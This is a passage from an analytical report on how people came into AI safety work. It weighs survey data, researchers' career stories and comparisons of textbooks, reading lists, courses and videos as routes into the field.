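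Content as a whole seems to have fallen to 15 per cent because conversations were added to the comparison, not because the list was taken away. Excluding particular people from the open answers leaves content with 15 of the remaining 65 percentage points, or about 23 per cent, which is within the 20 to 30 per cent range for the survey as a whole.

Rethink Priorities' surveys show a larger gap. In its *EA Survey 2020*, 21.5 per cent of respondents chose EA books from a list as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good. Of the 436 people who commented in their own words on what had affected their impact, only 19 mentioned reading books or articles, including *The Precipice*. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the list, since people who had already ticked "EA books" had no reason to mention them again.

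### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023 and published some of the results in 2026. The 329 people in the published table included staff at AI companies, at technical and policy organisations, and at groups that bring people into the field, as well as promising early-career people. They named their four most important career influences without seeing a list. The table gives some of the most common answers, along with two training programmes for comparison.

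| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS, a research training programme | 6 | 2% |
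| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |

Respondents mentioned the six authors 101 times in total. If nobody named more than one, 31 per cent of respondents credited at least one of the six, a larger share than credited a university group. If the same people named several, the share could be as low as 11 per cent. The published totals don't show how much the answers overlapped, so writing as a whole may have mattered either more or less than university groups did.

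Much less of this credit belongs to books on AI. Yudkowsky's 37 mentions could refer to the novel, the Sequences or later posts, and the blogger Scott Alexander is known mainly for essays. MacAskill's and Singer's best-known books are about charity and ethics. That leaves Bostrom and Ord, with 24 mentions between them, or 7 per cent of respondents if nobody named both. Some of those respondents may have meant Bostrom's academic papers. The published list includes only influences with at least five mentions, and neither Russell nor Christian is on it.

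The results don't show that Bostrom's writing had more influence than AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course that BlueDot Impact later ran, because *Superintelligence* had been out for nine years and the course had existed for about two. Many people also took the course through a student group and may have named the group instead. Someone who got a book from a group may likewise have named the group. In two of the personal stories that accompanied the results, the future researcher received a book at the start of university.

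Open Philanthropy found some respondents through organisations that run programmes for newcomers, which biases the results towards programmes over books. Sixty per cent of respondents named something that Open Philanthropy was supporting, and some may have thought of its grantees first because they knew it was running the survey.

The answers mostly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022. The two main textbooks and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did not exist then, so their absence from the list is not evidence against them. The funder's staff think that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter it directly. If so, MacAskill and Singer probably matter less to today's newcomers than the table suggests.

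### The EA Survey

Rethink Priorities' survey is open to anyone in the EA movement and reaches many more people, including some who are barely involved. In 2024, 12.7 per cent of respondents said they had first heard of EA from a book, article or blog post. Only personal contacts (17.9 per cent) and 80,000 Hours (15.8 per cent) were more common sources.

Of the 220 people in that 12.7 per cent who gave details, 111 named a book, 65 an article and 24 a blog. If they were typical of that group, about 6 per cent of all respondents first heard of EA from a book.

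The leading titles were not about AI. Of the 111 people, 33 named *Doing Good Better*, 23 named Singer's *The Life You Can Save* and 10 named his *The Most Good You Can Do*. Another 10 remembered that the book was by Singer but didn't give a title, and five named Yudkowsky's novel. At most 30 of the 111 can therefore have found EA through a book on AI. Singer's books together had 43 mentions in 2024, more than *Doing Good Better*. The order was similar in the *EA Survey 2022*, where Singer also led.

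Answers in other categories can also involve books. Several people who chose LessWrong went on to mention the novel, and a person who first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours may have ordered one of its free books the same day. How people found the survey also biases the results. About 18 per cent came through 80,000 Hours, and excluding them lowers the share who first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent. No publisher sends its readers a link to the survey, so people who know EA only from a book are probably under-represented.

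Respondents cite books more often as a factor in getting involved than as the way they first heard about the field. Between a fifth and a third chose a book as a factor in getting involved, though they could choose as many factors as they liked. This fits the 2020 pattern for Bostrom, in which many people read a book after they had already become interested.

Small changes in the wording of a question also affect the results. In 2020, 21.5 per cent of respondents chose EA books as a major influence, and the question had no time limit. In 2022 and 2024, Rethink Priorities asked only about the previous 12 months. Books made up 6 per cent of all choices in 2022 and 4.6 per cent in 2024. Respondents made an average of 2.36 and 2.69 choices in those years, so roughly 14 and 12 per cent of them chose books. Most of the fall since 2020 probably reflects the new time limit. People who had joined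 recently chose books more often than longer-standing members did, as one would expect if people read the introductory books early on.

Rethink Priorities also asked in 2020 what had led people to change their minds or learn something important about how to do good. Books came third, after 80,000 Hours and personal contacts. Groups and personal contacts were far ahead as sources of valuable new connections. A survey that asks about careers will partly measure introductions to people such as supervisors, which a book can't provide even if it persuades someone that a problem is serious.

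### Do books make people more engaged?

Highly engaged respondents to the 2024 survey were twice as likely as less engaged ones to say a book was important in getting them involved. The gap was about as large for several other factors.

| Important for getting involved | Highly engaged | Less engaged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | 24.9% | 3.3% | 7.5 |
| Personal contact | 60.9% | 26.5% | 2.3 |
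| EA group | 40.5% | 19.0% | 2.1 |
| Book | 36.1% | 18.3% | 2.0 |
| Podcast | 22.8% | 16.5% | 1.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% | 1.1 |
| GiveWell, a charity evaluator | 30.9% | 38.2% | 0.8 |

Books may well have drawn some of these people in. But people who join a group often start reading what its members recommend, in which case the engagement came first. Others may have read the books and gone to the meetings because they already cared about the subject. The survey doesn't record when people read a book or became engaged, so it can't separate these explanations. A randomised giveaway like the one proposed in New Zealand could separate them.

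Part of the table is also circular. Rethink Priorities asked people to rate their own engagement and gave attending an EA Global conference as an example of considerable engagement. That alone would make highly engaged people more likely to credit the conference. Its example of mild engagement, however, was reading *Doing Good Better*, so somebody who had read the book and done little else would count as less engaged. The link between engagement and reading could therefore be stronger than the table suggests, but it would still not show whether one caused the other.

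### How much people say they have read

Questions about influence don't count people who read a book but didn't think it changed them. Two-thirds of ML Safety Scholars graduates had already read a book on AI safety, far more than the share of respondents who credited any author in the 2023 survey. The two groups are too different to compare directly, but reading a book is evidently much more common than ranking it among the four biggest influences on a career.

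LessWrong's community survey is unusual in asking how much of a long work people have read. In the 2023 round, 38 per cent of those who answered the question said they had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, 59 per cent said they had read at least half, and 9 per cent said they had read none. If the answers are accurate, that is a lot of reading for such a long collection.

The respondents were 558 users of a website that Yudkowsky founded, and about 16 per cent worked or studied in AI. Their answers show that some people in this community will read a very long work over several years without a course, but not that a newcomer with eight weeks would do the same. The question also didn't distinguish the ebook from the original posts.

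Yudkowsky's novel was the most common way people had found LessWrong, at 28.5 per cent. Among those who had arrived within the previous five years, the figure was 21.5 per cent, which implies roughly 38 per cent for longer-standing members. The novel was still the most common source for the newer group, but by a much smaller margin, just ahead of Scott Alexander's blog.

### Counting only the people who stayed

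All these surveys mostly leave out people who lost interest, and Rose describes the 2020 results as mainly data about success stories. Suppose a book reaches 10,000 people and 100 of them enter the field, while a fellowship reaches 500 and 50 of them do. In a survey of those 150 entrants, twice as many would credit the book as the fellowship, although the fellowship's participants were ten times as likely to enter as the book's readers. A funder deciding where to spend the next pound would need to compare the rates of entry as well as the numbers of entrants.

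The surveys also miss people who disliked a book. Rethink Priorities makes this point about every influence it asks about. People who were put off by something have probably left, and those who remain tend to avoid what they expect not to enjoy. So even if everyone who read a book reported a benefit, giving it to many more people might not help them in the same way.

Surveying established people can also make books look less important than they were. Somebody who read *Superintelligence* at 19 and answers a survey at 29 has since had colleagues, mentors and jobs, and may list those in the four available places instead of the book. In 2020, OpenAI scored well partly because its employees said that working there had increased the good they could do. No newcomer could have given that answer, and each answer like it leaves less room for earlier influences.

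Faulty memory is another source of error. Open Philanthropy asked respondents when they would ideally have heard of EA, but warned that they might remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they were. They might also want to look like ideal members of the community. Both biases could lead respondents to credit a respected book over a chance conversation or a job that happened to be available.

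### AI experts outside the field

One way around the problem is to survey people who mostly didn't enter the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics and a tenth safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and about 10 per cent replied.

Field asked respondents to rate how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well", but did not ask what they had read. The table shows how many had never heard of each safety term or had only heard of it.

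| Term | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to check) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they knew more and thought better) | 77% | 80% |

The paper's abstract states that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. This contradicts the table, in which 37 per cent knew at least a little about the term.

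Knowing a term is weak evidence of having read a book. Field took the safety terms from reviews of the research literature, and an expert could have learned them from a paper, a talk or a colleague. The respondents who knew least about the terms were also the least worried about catastrophe. Field suggests starting by explaining the basic concepts, but people who were already worried may have read more.

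In the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one short passage to read, such as an extract from Russell or an ordinary news story about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. This design can test whether reading a few pages changes an expert's mind, but that is much less reading than a whole book.

The answers put a rough limit on the reach of *Superintelligence*, which explains instrumental convergence at length. Anyone who had read that part and remembered it should know at least a little about the term, so at most 37 per cent of the respondents, and 30 per cent of the academics, had read and remembered it more than ten years after the book came out. The share is probably lower still among all the researchers Field emailed, because people who already knew something about AI safety had more reason to reply.

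## What individual researchers say they read first

Personal accounts can show the steps between reading a book and starting a career, which survey percentages can't. If a researcher remembers reading a book, then joining a group and then taking a job, at least one person has taken that route, and the order of events is some evidence of what led to what. But the account doesn't show how many other people took the same route, or whether the researcher would have ended up in the same job without the book.

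In the published accounts, books usually come early but rarely lead straight to a job. A student group, a course or a conversation tends to come in between. People who have entered the field since 2024 mostly say they started with a video, a website or another person.

### Nine stories published by a funder

Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds groups, courses and events for people who might work on AI risk. In 2026 Bergal published nine career stories along with results from the 2023 survey. Each person explained how they came to their present work, then which influences were most important or "counterfactual", meaning that things would have turned out differently without them.

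Five of the nine stories mention a book-length work. Only two people, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, name one when describing what mattered most.

| Person and current work | Book | How they came across it | What they name as most important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Read it at 14 | The novel, a summer camp, a student group, a careers call, internships |
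| Ryan Kidd, MATS | The same novel, then *The Precipice* | Read the novel at high school and *The Precipice* during a PhD | A student group first, *The Precipice* second, the novel fourth |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | *Superintelligence* | Someone handed him a copy in his first week of university | People, grants, MATS |
| Gabriel Wu, OpenAI | *The Precipice* | Received a copy as a first-year student | Harvard's AI safety group, visits to a shared research office |
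| Catherine Brewer, Coefficient Giving | *Doing Good Better* | Read it after finding 80,000 Hours online | Friends in Oxford, a summer fellowship in AI governance |

Nanda listed his influences in rough chronological order, and the novel comes first because he read it first. Kidd ranked his seven influences by importance and put *The Precipice* second, which is the strongest credit any of the nine gives to a book.

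Three of the nine stories involve *Superintelligence* or *The Precipice*, the only two of these books that argue at any length that AI is dangerous. Only one of the three people, Kidd, reports that the book changed his mind. He had moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and says *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing threat to humanity and that he should work on it immediately.

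Hobbhahn and Wu each received a book, but the stories about them don't mention whether they read it. Hobbhahn later studied machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety, so he evidently took the argument seriously, wherever he learned it. Wu joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a Harvard dining hall to talk about threats to humanity. If the people who gave him the book also told him about the meetings, nobody could separate the effect of the book from that of the invitation.

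### The years between the book and the job

Hobbhahn was a student when he received *Superintelligence* in 2015, and he began safety research on the side in 2022. He then paused his PhD, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A survey sent two months after the gift, like the one in New Zealand, would have been too early to record his change of career.

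Nanda's route was also slow. The novel led him to LessWrong and effective altruism, and he later joined the EA group at Cambridge, but he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was rather weird and vague. In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he didn't need to be certain before trying it, and introduced him to people working on it. After graduating in 2020, he nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but chose a year of safety internships instead.

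The novel made Nanda curious about the community, and the adviser and the internships made the work look like a job he could get. Bergal suspects that events and programmes often make the work seem similarly attainable to people who have so far followed the subject online in an abstract way. Brewer similarly went from a website to a book about effective altruism and then to a student group, where arguments with friends about AI eventually made the subject interesting.

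Bergal's question probably favoured people and events over books, because a chance conversation feels as if it could easily not have happened. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, thinks he owes his job partly to talking to the organisation's head in a hot tub at a student retreat. A student who cares about threats to humanity would probably come across *The Precipice* eventually, so getting a particular copy may seem less decisive, even if the book's argument mattered a great deal.

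Books may also have influenced the four people who don't mention one in their stories. Kaufman knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, and Max Nadeau, now at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime. Neither explains the source of the idea, which could have been a book, a film or an article. The other two found effective altruism through friends or by searching for good charities.

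Bergal admits picking the stories partly to illustrate a point, and published them to encourage more people to run groups, courses and events. Two of the nine work at Coefficient Giving. Nanda's account is in his own words, but the AI model Claude summarised the others' life stories, and a summary can easily leave out a book. Most of the nine had entered the field by 2022, before either of the main textbooks existed.

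### The same people, asked something else

Kidd has told his story more than once, and he doesn't always mention the books. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he explained his background by talking about his physics PhD, his student group and the scouts, where he had learned to manage people. He also described the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, from which MATS chose the five people in its pilot. The description of his episode of *BlueDot Stories*, BlueDot Impact's interview series, credits his discovery of effective altruism during the PhD.

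These versions don't contradict the list he gave Bergal, because someone explaining how he learned to run a programme has no particular reason to mention a book about existential risk.

Hobbhahn is also one of the alumni MATS quotes on its website. He writes that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the programme, because it let the founders get to know and trust one another. None of the alumni quoted there credits a book. Most praise mentors, colleagues and the chance to learn quickly, as expected on a page meant to attract applicants. Although the page is good evidence of what people valued about MATS, it provides almost no evidence of what they had read before they applied.

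Kane's *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026), a long account of the programme from January to March 2026, describes working hours, mentors, computing budgets and software in detail but recommends no books. MATS was Kane's introduction to AI safety research. The omission doesn't show that Kane had read no books, since the retrospective was meant to help future participants get through the programme.

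### People who entered since 2024

Recent entrants' accounts of what first convinced them are more useful. Milos Borenovic ran a financial technology company until 2023 and now works at Lucid Computing, which builds tools for checking what AI systems are running in data centres. In BlueDot Impact's *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, released in March 2026, the interviewer asked him which arguments about AI risk had been most convincing. He named video clips by the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles rather than a book.

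The clips explained the difference between a machine's final goal and the intermediate goals that help it reach that goal, and why people would struggle to change the final goal of a machine more capable than themselves. Borenovic then took two BlueDot courses in 2024, on alignment and governance, and calls them his entrance door to the field.

Bostrom had made much the same argument in *Superintelligence* ten years earlier. Borenovic may therefore have picked up ideas from the book without reading it, like the survey respondents who learned about them from *Wait But Why*. He may also have read the textbook section among BlueDot's governance readings without thinking of it as part of a book.

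Montoya also started with a Robert Miles video, according to *My Journey Towards AI Safety Research* (2025). He is a physicist who builds fraud-detection models for the online marketplace Mercado Libre. He went from the video to 80,000 Hours and from there to effective altruism, and hoped to become a safety researcher within about two years. *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research (2025)*, written by someone one month into the same move from data science, draws on Nanda's advice about entering the field. It may also be by Montoya, so it shouldn't count as a second case.

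YouTube's recommendations also seem to have played a part. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) is by a freelance web designer who was worried in late 2025 about how AI was changing web design. YouTube recommended a video about the *AI 2027* scenario from the channel AI in Context, and the designer suspects the recommendation was based on signs of that worry.

After the video, the designer turned to some further reading, an introductory course on effective altruism, newsletters and a short BlueDot course. By June 2026 the designer had nearly finished two volunteer projects for AI safety organisations but had no confirmed paid work in the field, and so was still a newcomer. The two free textbooks were available to both Montoya and the designer, but neither mentions them.

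In *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026), where new members of LessWrong introduce themselves, a 19-year-old engineering student from Iraq says the site led them to AI safety. The student had won a place on BlueDot's technical course and was reading the Sequences, so they were reading this very long work after they had become interested in AI safety. A behaviour analyst in the same thread first heard about AI risk from a partner who works in effective altruism. The analyst had mostly read material from 80,000 Hours and the works it cites, which could include books.

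Other accounts give most of the credit to people and courses. The undated *To the bat mobile: my mid career transition into AI safety* credits an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a contact at Effective Altruism UK and a BlueDot facilitator. BlueDot's descriptions of its six interviews from December 2025 to March 2026 mention courses, mentors and community, but no books. BlueDot wrote those descriptions partly to promote its courses.

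These accounts show that someone can now go from knowing nothing about AI safety to taking a course, and in Borenovic's case to getting a job, and not remember a book as part of the reason. They don't show that videos have replaced books, because there are few of them and they were easy to find online. People who discover a subject through YouTube may also be more likely to post about their progress than people who discover it in a library.

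Books still reach people who know little about AI risk. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone who followed Scott Alexander's blog but hadn't thought much about AI risk. Alexander's review prompted this reader to pick up Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the reader then went to LessWrong to see what others thought of it. This is an account of reading a book rather than of starting a career.

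### A reader who gave up, then finished

People who start a book and lose interest seldom write about it. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is an exception, written by a data scientist who helped to organise effective altruism in Finland. She had a master's degree in computer science and had worked in machine learning for several years, so she was the kind of reader the field might have wanted to recruit.

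In 2019 one researcher borrowed *Superintelligence* from the library after a member of her local group asked whether she had read it. She soon gave up because it was summer, the book bored her, and the subject didn't seem relevant to anything. She also looked at "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known research paper, and thought it listed good habits that any machine learning engineer would follow anyway.

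After giving up on the book, she avoided the subject, because she assumed that people who worried about AI had learned something from the rest of *Superintelligence* that she didn't know. She began telling others that she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Some of them took her doubts as expert judgement, and one told her they now took AI risk less seriously because she didn't seem to think it was important.

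She finished the book in 2021, and it made her take AI risk "way less seriously". She thought Bostrom explained well why the most obvious safety measures would be hard to carry out. But he also discussed copying the values of AI systems built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse, which made it hard for her to trust even the more sensible chapters. One sentence on MIRI's website, about civilisation depending on people writing code that works the first time, convinced her more than the whole book did.

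She liked *Human Compatible* much better. Russell connected the risks to existing technology, such as recommendation systems, and she found the technical parts credible. The book persuaded her that people could do meaningful work on AI safety, though the problem still seemed far from her own job. She then took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and still had no settled view afterwards. She would look like a success in a survey that recorded only what people had read, because she had finished two books and taken a course.

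A friend of hers who researched algorithms also read both books and everything else on a list she had given him. He found *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts" and Russell clearly sane, but decided the whole subject was too weird to get involved in. Surveys of people in the field miss readers like him who chose not to join it.

### Three people who named *Superintelligence*

The data scientist eventually asked others what they had read before they became convinced that AI risk was important. In her local group, the most common answer was that they had always known it was, and had started reading for that reason. If they later said in a survey that a book had influenced them, the book might have strengthened a view they already held.

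She then looked on the course's Slack, an online chat service, for people who had worked or trained in machine learning before they became interested in AI safety. Three such people replied. They had first heard about the subject in different places, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. She was surprised, given her own reaction, and wondered whether people who end up in the field either like the passage about aliens or can ignore it because the rest persuades them.

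A commenter on her essay remembered receiving one of her messages and not mentioning *Superintelligence* in reply. She explained that she hadn't counted this person among the three because, as she understood the reply, they had become interested in AI safety before doing any work in machine learning. One other person she had written to never answered.

The commenter had studied a little AI at university beforehand, and had read *Superintelligence* some years earlier and liked it. She wrote that if she had known this, she could have counted four people out of four, or three out of four if the book hadn't really influenced the commenter. Her original report still stands, but a count this small depends heavily on who is included.

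It also shows how easily an open question can fail to identify someone who has read a book. The commenter had read the book and thought well of it, but didn't mention it when she asked what had been convincing. Everyone she contacted had also joined an AI safety course, so she could find people whom *Superintelligence* had helped to persuade, but not people like her friend, who read it and stayed out of AI safety.

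## How books compare with reading lists and posts

Most students who compared a draft of the *AI Safety Atlas* with a reading list preferred the draft, according to the team that wrote it. There is no good evidence that they read more of it or learned more from it. Participants also give high ratings to courses built on reading lists, and some courses now mix a book with articles and videos.

### One author or many

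UBC AI Safety, a student group at the University of British Columbia, used the Atlas for its technical introduction in 2024–25. Its founders, Lucy and Josh, noted that many other university groups combine several sources, such as BlueDot Impact's courses. They weren't sure which approach was better.

They valued the Atlas because its chapters are about equally difficult. In any class, some students are bored while others are lost. A reading list can make this worse by putting a simple blog post before a technical paper, so that the same student is bored by one and lost in the other. But a couple of UBC's students asked in their feedback forms for more varied texts, so that they would see more than one view of the subject.

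UBC never taught this course from a reading list, so the founders were comparing their own experience with what they knew of other groups. The students' requests are also hard to weigh, because anyone who was happy with a single textbook had little reason to say so. Josh Thorsteinson of UBC AI Safety, presumably the same Josh, sounded more confident in an earlier comment on the Atlas team's 2025 application to Manifund, where he called the book the right choice for the course. The founders' more doubtful verdict, written for other organisers, is probably the better guide, since people usually comment on funding applications to help a project get money.

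UBC's results don't favour either format. Attendance held up well, but the founders thought the free dinners might be the reason. Students' anonymous answers about whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI differed little between the first session (22 students) and the last (16), but a course with a reading list might have done no better.

Jones found that most of the very low ratings on BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course came from people who thought an item was too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers, and that people disagreed about which of the two the same item was. A textbook written at one level will therefore suit some students every week but never suit others. A consistent level of difficulty helps most when the organiser also sorts students by technical knowledge, as UBC roughly did.

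A textbook can also save organisers work. UBC's policy reading group had no fixed text, and its facilitators spent two to four hours a week choosing readings and planning the session. But an organiser can avoid most of this work by copying BlueDot's list, so a textbook saves much work only when the alternative is a homemade list.

### When students could choose

The most direct comparison is in the Atlas team's first application to Manifund. The team reported that 90 per cent of participants at ML4Good bootcamps preferred a draft of the textbook to BlueDot's materials. It had also noticed that students who could read either BlueDot's list or a single text overwhelmingly chose the text without prompting.

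The application doesn't give the number of participants or the wording of the question, and it's unclear whether they had read both. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the authors, had taught at six of the bootcamps, so some participants may have been judging their teacher's book. The sample size is a smaller worry. Even if only 20 people answered and 18 preferred the draft, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 68 to 99 per cent. Most of these students probably did prefer the draft, though perhaps by a smaller majority than the figure implies.

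Students may also choose a text and not finish it. A student offered a dozen links or one document may pick the document because it looks like less work, then give up on page ten.

The team thought a list was harder to learn from. Its students complained that they could rarely read just one post, because it would assume knowledge they lacked and link to other posts, which linked to more. Different writers also use different terms for closely related problems, such as "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming", and a beginner can't easily tell whether the difference matters. A textbook can define one term and use it throughout.

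The team also linked reading lists to dropout. Markov Grey, the lead author, had seen about half the participants leave list-based groups by the fourth week, and often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 were still attending regularly at the end. Students most often complained about the pace, or about estimated reading times that were far too short. But BlueDot also used a list, and in March 2024 it kept 74 per cent of participants until the last taught session, so lists evidently don't have to drive people away.

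Grey, a participant in 2022, responded by writing a one-page summary of every paper and post on the course. Groups shared the summaries, including with people who wanted to read them instead of the originals. The summaries were one of the inspirations for the Atlas textbook, which the team planned to summarise in a similar way, with a page for each chapter and a paragraph for each section.

### Why ratings can't rank the formats

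Readers have rated both the Atlas and BlueDot's materials out of 5, which makes it tempting to compare the averages.

| Material | Average rating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, core videos | 4.5 | Jones |
| BlueDot, all core items | 4.35 | Jones |
| BlueDot, core and optional items | 4.27 | Jones |
| Atlas, newer chapters | 4.2 | Manifund |
| Atlas, older chapters | 3.7 | Manifund |
| BlueDot, two lowest-rated items | 3.7 | Jones |

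BlueDot's core items were rated 0.15 points higher than the Atlas's newer chapters, but this doesn't show that reading lists are better. The ratings came from different people on different courses, and the texts varied greatly in length. Someone who gives a chapter a 4 usually hasn't read the articles a list would have offered on the same subject, so we can't tell from the rating which they would prefer. To rank the formats, the same people would have to read and rate both, or an organiser would have to assign the formats at random.

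BlueDot can also raise its average score by removing what people dislike. After the March course, it dropped an article about the chip maker Nvidia that had scored 3.7. The Atlas team has to rewrite its chapter on goal misgeneralisation (when a system learns a different goal from the one its designers intended), because dropping it would leave a gap in the book.

The Atlas's newer chapters scored 0.5 points higher than its older ones, more than three times the gap between the newer chapters and BlueDot's core items. How well a piece is written may matter more to readers than whether it belongs to a book or a list.

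People who took BlueDot's course liked its reading list. In the survey at the end of the March 2024 course, 63 per cent of responses named the resources and exercises among the most valuable parts, compared with 50 per cent for the group discussions. One participant was grateful for a curated list because there is so much material.

Yet participants on the next course told BlueDot Impact in interviews that its own explainers were some of the best readings, and some wanted one for every week. A set of weekly explainers by one organisation would be close to a short textbook. According to Jones, BlueDot wrote its introduction to scalable oversight because it couldn't find a good one. A curator can only choose from what other people have written, so when nobody has explained a subject well, someone has to write the explanation, as a textbook author would.

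### What researchers and academics wanted

A small pilot study in 2022 tested which introductions to AI safety appealed to machine learning researchers. It recruited participants at random from researchers who had published papers at three leading conferences in 2021. Everyone went through the same eight pieces in a set order, and 28 to 30 people rated each piece on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

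Averaged over the three questions, the favourite was a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. It was followed by a talk by Vael Gates about interviews with AI researchers and a piece by Sam Bowman for researchers who work on language. Pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell came next, then a talk by Paul Christiano. An article by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last, although both were popular in effective altruism.

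The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces written by and for machine learning researchers. They often complained that a piece was too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears, or lacked empirical evidence. But the least popular pieces also argued most directly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the researchers may have disliked the conclusion as much as the style. The set order could also have affected the ratings, since the first piece someone reads on the subject may influence how they judge the rest.

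The study tested mainly short readings and talks, and no books. Carlsmith made his argument in a long report, but the researchers got the first 37 minutes of a talk because the organisers chose short pieces. If the preference extends to books, a technical textbook should appeal to such readers more than *Superintelligence* does. That would fit the Finnish data scientist who found Bostrom boring and Russell credible. This is a guess from old evidence, though, and researchers may be more willing to discuss extreme risks now than in 2022.

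*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports an even older survey, from early 2021, in which AI Safety Support, an organisation for people trying to enter the field, asked people what they needed. Academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas than people in industry were. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. The groups were small, with 27 or 31 academics and 38 or 89 people from industry, depending on the question.

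This doesn't mean that academics preferred lists to books, since a textbook is one kind of overview and neither of the main textbooks existed yet. A former member of AI Safety Support commented that about half the respondents seemed to have come from the audience of the YouTuber Robert Miles, so people who found the subject through videos were asking for something to read. The commenter added that a substantial fraction of respondents had asked for help that already existed without their knowing it. A well-publicised list of what is available would help them more than another book.

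### A book with a list around it

Lens Academy's six-week introduction is the clearest mixture of the two formats. It combines the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with readings from the book's website and elsewhere, an AI tutor and a weekly group meeting. Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* explains why the course uses the book. While preparing an earlier course, the staff found few articles or videos that explained the danger of superintelligence clearly to beginners, and a chapter of this book was often the best introduction to a point.

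Lens believes that the book works better on newcomers than on people already in the field, because it relies on parables and analogies rather than detailed evidence. It has little evidence for this. One of the course's creators had run a trial book club that seemed a great success, and several people had mentioned the book when they applied for a guidance call with AI Safety Quest, which helps people enter the field. One reader replied that they were an insider and liked the book. Another commenter made the more careful claim that the book doesn't much change the minds of insiders who think the risk is low.

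Lens Academy also chose a single book because of what it wants to achieve. It complains that most introductions touch on many topics without going deep on the ones that matter most, and it hopes the book will convince enough people to bring about a global pause in developing superintelligence. An organiser who wants students to weigh several opinions would have less reason to spend six weeks on one argument.

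*Reflections on Lens Academy*, written by a course participant, describes the book as the anchor of the course, with other resources around it. When a term was unfamiliar, the participant asked the AI tutor instead of opening LessWrong, Wikipedia or ChatGPT in another tab. Members of the group also sent one another papers, podcasts and LessWrong posts between meetings, so the book didn't replace posts for them. But the participant was already reading books, papers and posts before the course began, and might have kept doing so regardless of what the course assigned.

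Another participant recommended the course but called the book "table stakes", and credited the discussion questions, the tutor and the weekly meetings instead. If so, a course with the same structure and a good reading list might work just as well.

Other mixtures use a shortened textbook or part of one. The Center for AI Safety offers an abridged Coursera course, and BlueDot uses one section of the Center's book. Both are short enough to fit into a busy week. The Atlas team has instead added short outside material to its textbook's website, which shows definitions from AISafety.info when a reader hovers over technical terms. Segerie has written both a textbook and a piece that BlueDot included in its interpretability curriculum.

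These exchanges support the Atlas team's claim to complement BlueDot's curation, at least among the people who produce the materials. The team wants other people to build courses on its explanations. But a student with three hours a week may not have time for both a chapter and six articles, and somebody has to decide which to leave out.

### Staying current and hearing several sides

Organisers can change a reading list faster than authors can publish a new edition of a printed textbook. BlueDot Impact revised its alignment course between the March and June 2024 rounds. It explained at the time that it had removed an introductory week on machine learning that had confused people. According to its review of the June round, it also added a session on robustness, unlearning and control.

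The Atlas team replies that an online textbook needn't wait for one. They edit in shared documents and export changes straight to the website. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave the project its first grant through Manifund, thought university courses might be slower to update than an online textbook, and wondered whether the Atlas should eventually become a wiki. A co-leader of the ENS course also named quick updates as one of the book's strengths.

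The team was less confident by 2025. It called falling out of date a big risk and said that if its AI tools couldn't keep the material current, it would have to cover much less or find money for more writers. Even with better tools, an author has to check that a revised section fits the rest of the chapter.

The authors also argued that replacing old links with new ones isn't enough to update a reading list. If students keep getting stuck at the same point, a newer post may not help, but an author can rewrite the explanation. The Atlas team did this using feedback from its own students, while BlueDot could only rewrite the pieces it had written itself.

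On disagreement, the Atlas team points out that the book draws on hundreds of sources from universities, companies and independent researchers. But the UBC students who asked for more variety were already reading the Atlas. One supporter liked the material on risks and planned to use it at a bootcamp, but didn't want it to be participants' only perspective on the future of AI.

A list doesn't guarantee balance either, because one curator chooses everything on it. Some of the people BlueDot interviewed thought its course gave too much attention to near-term risks, and an equal number thought it gave too much to long-term ones. That could mean the balance was about right, or that a list of separate pieces left people unsure what the course as a whole was arguing.

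### Chatbots and question-and-answer sites

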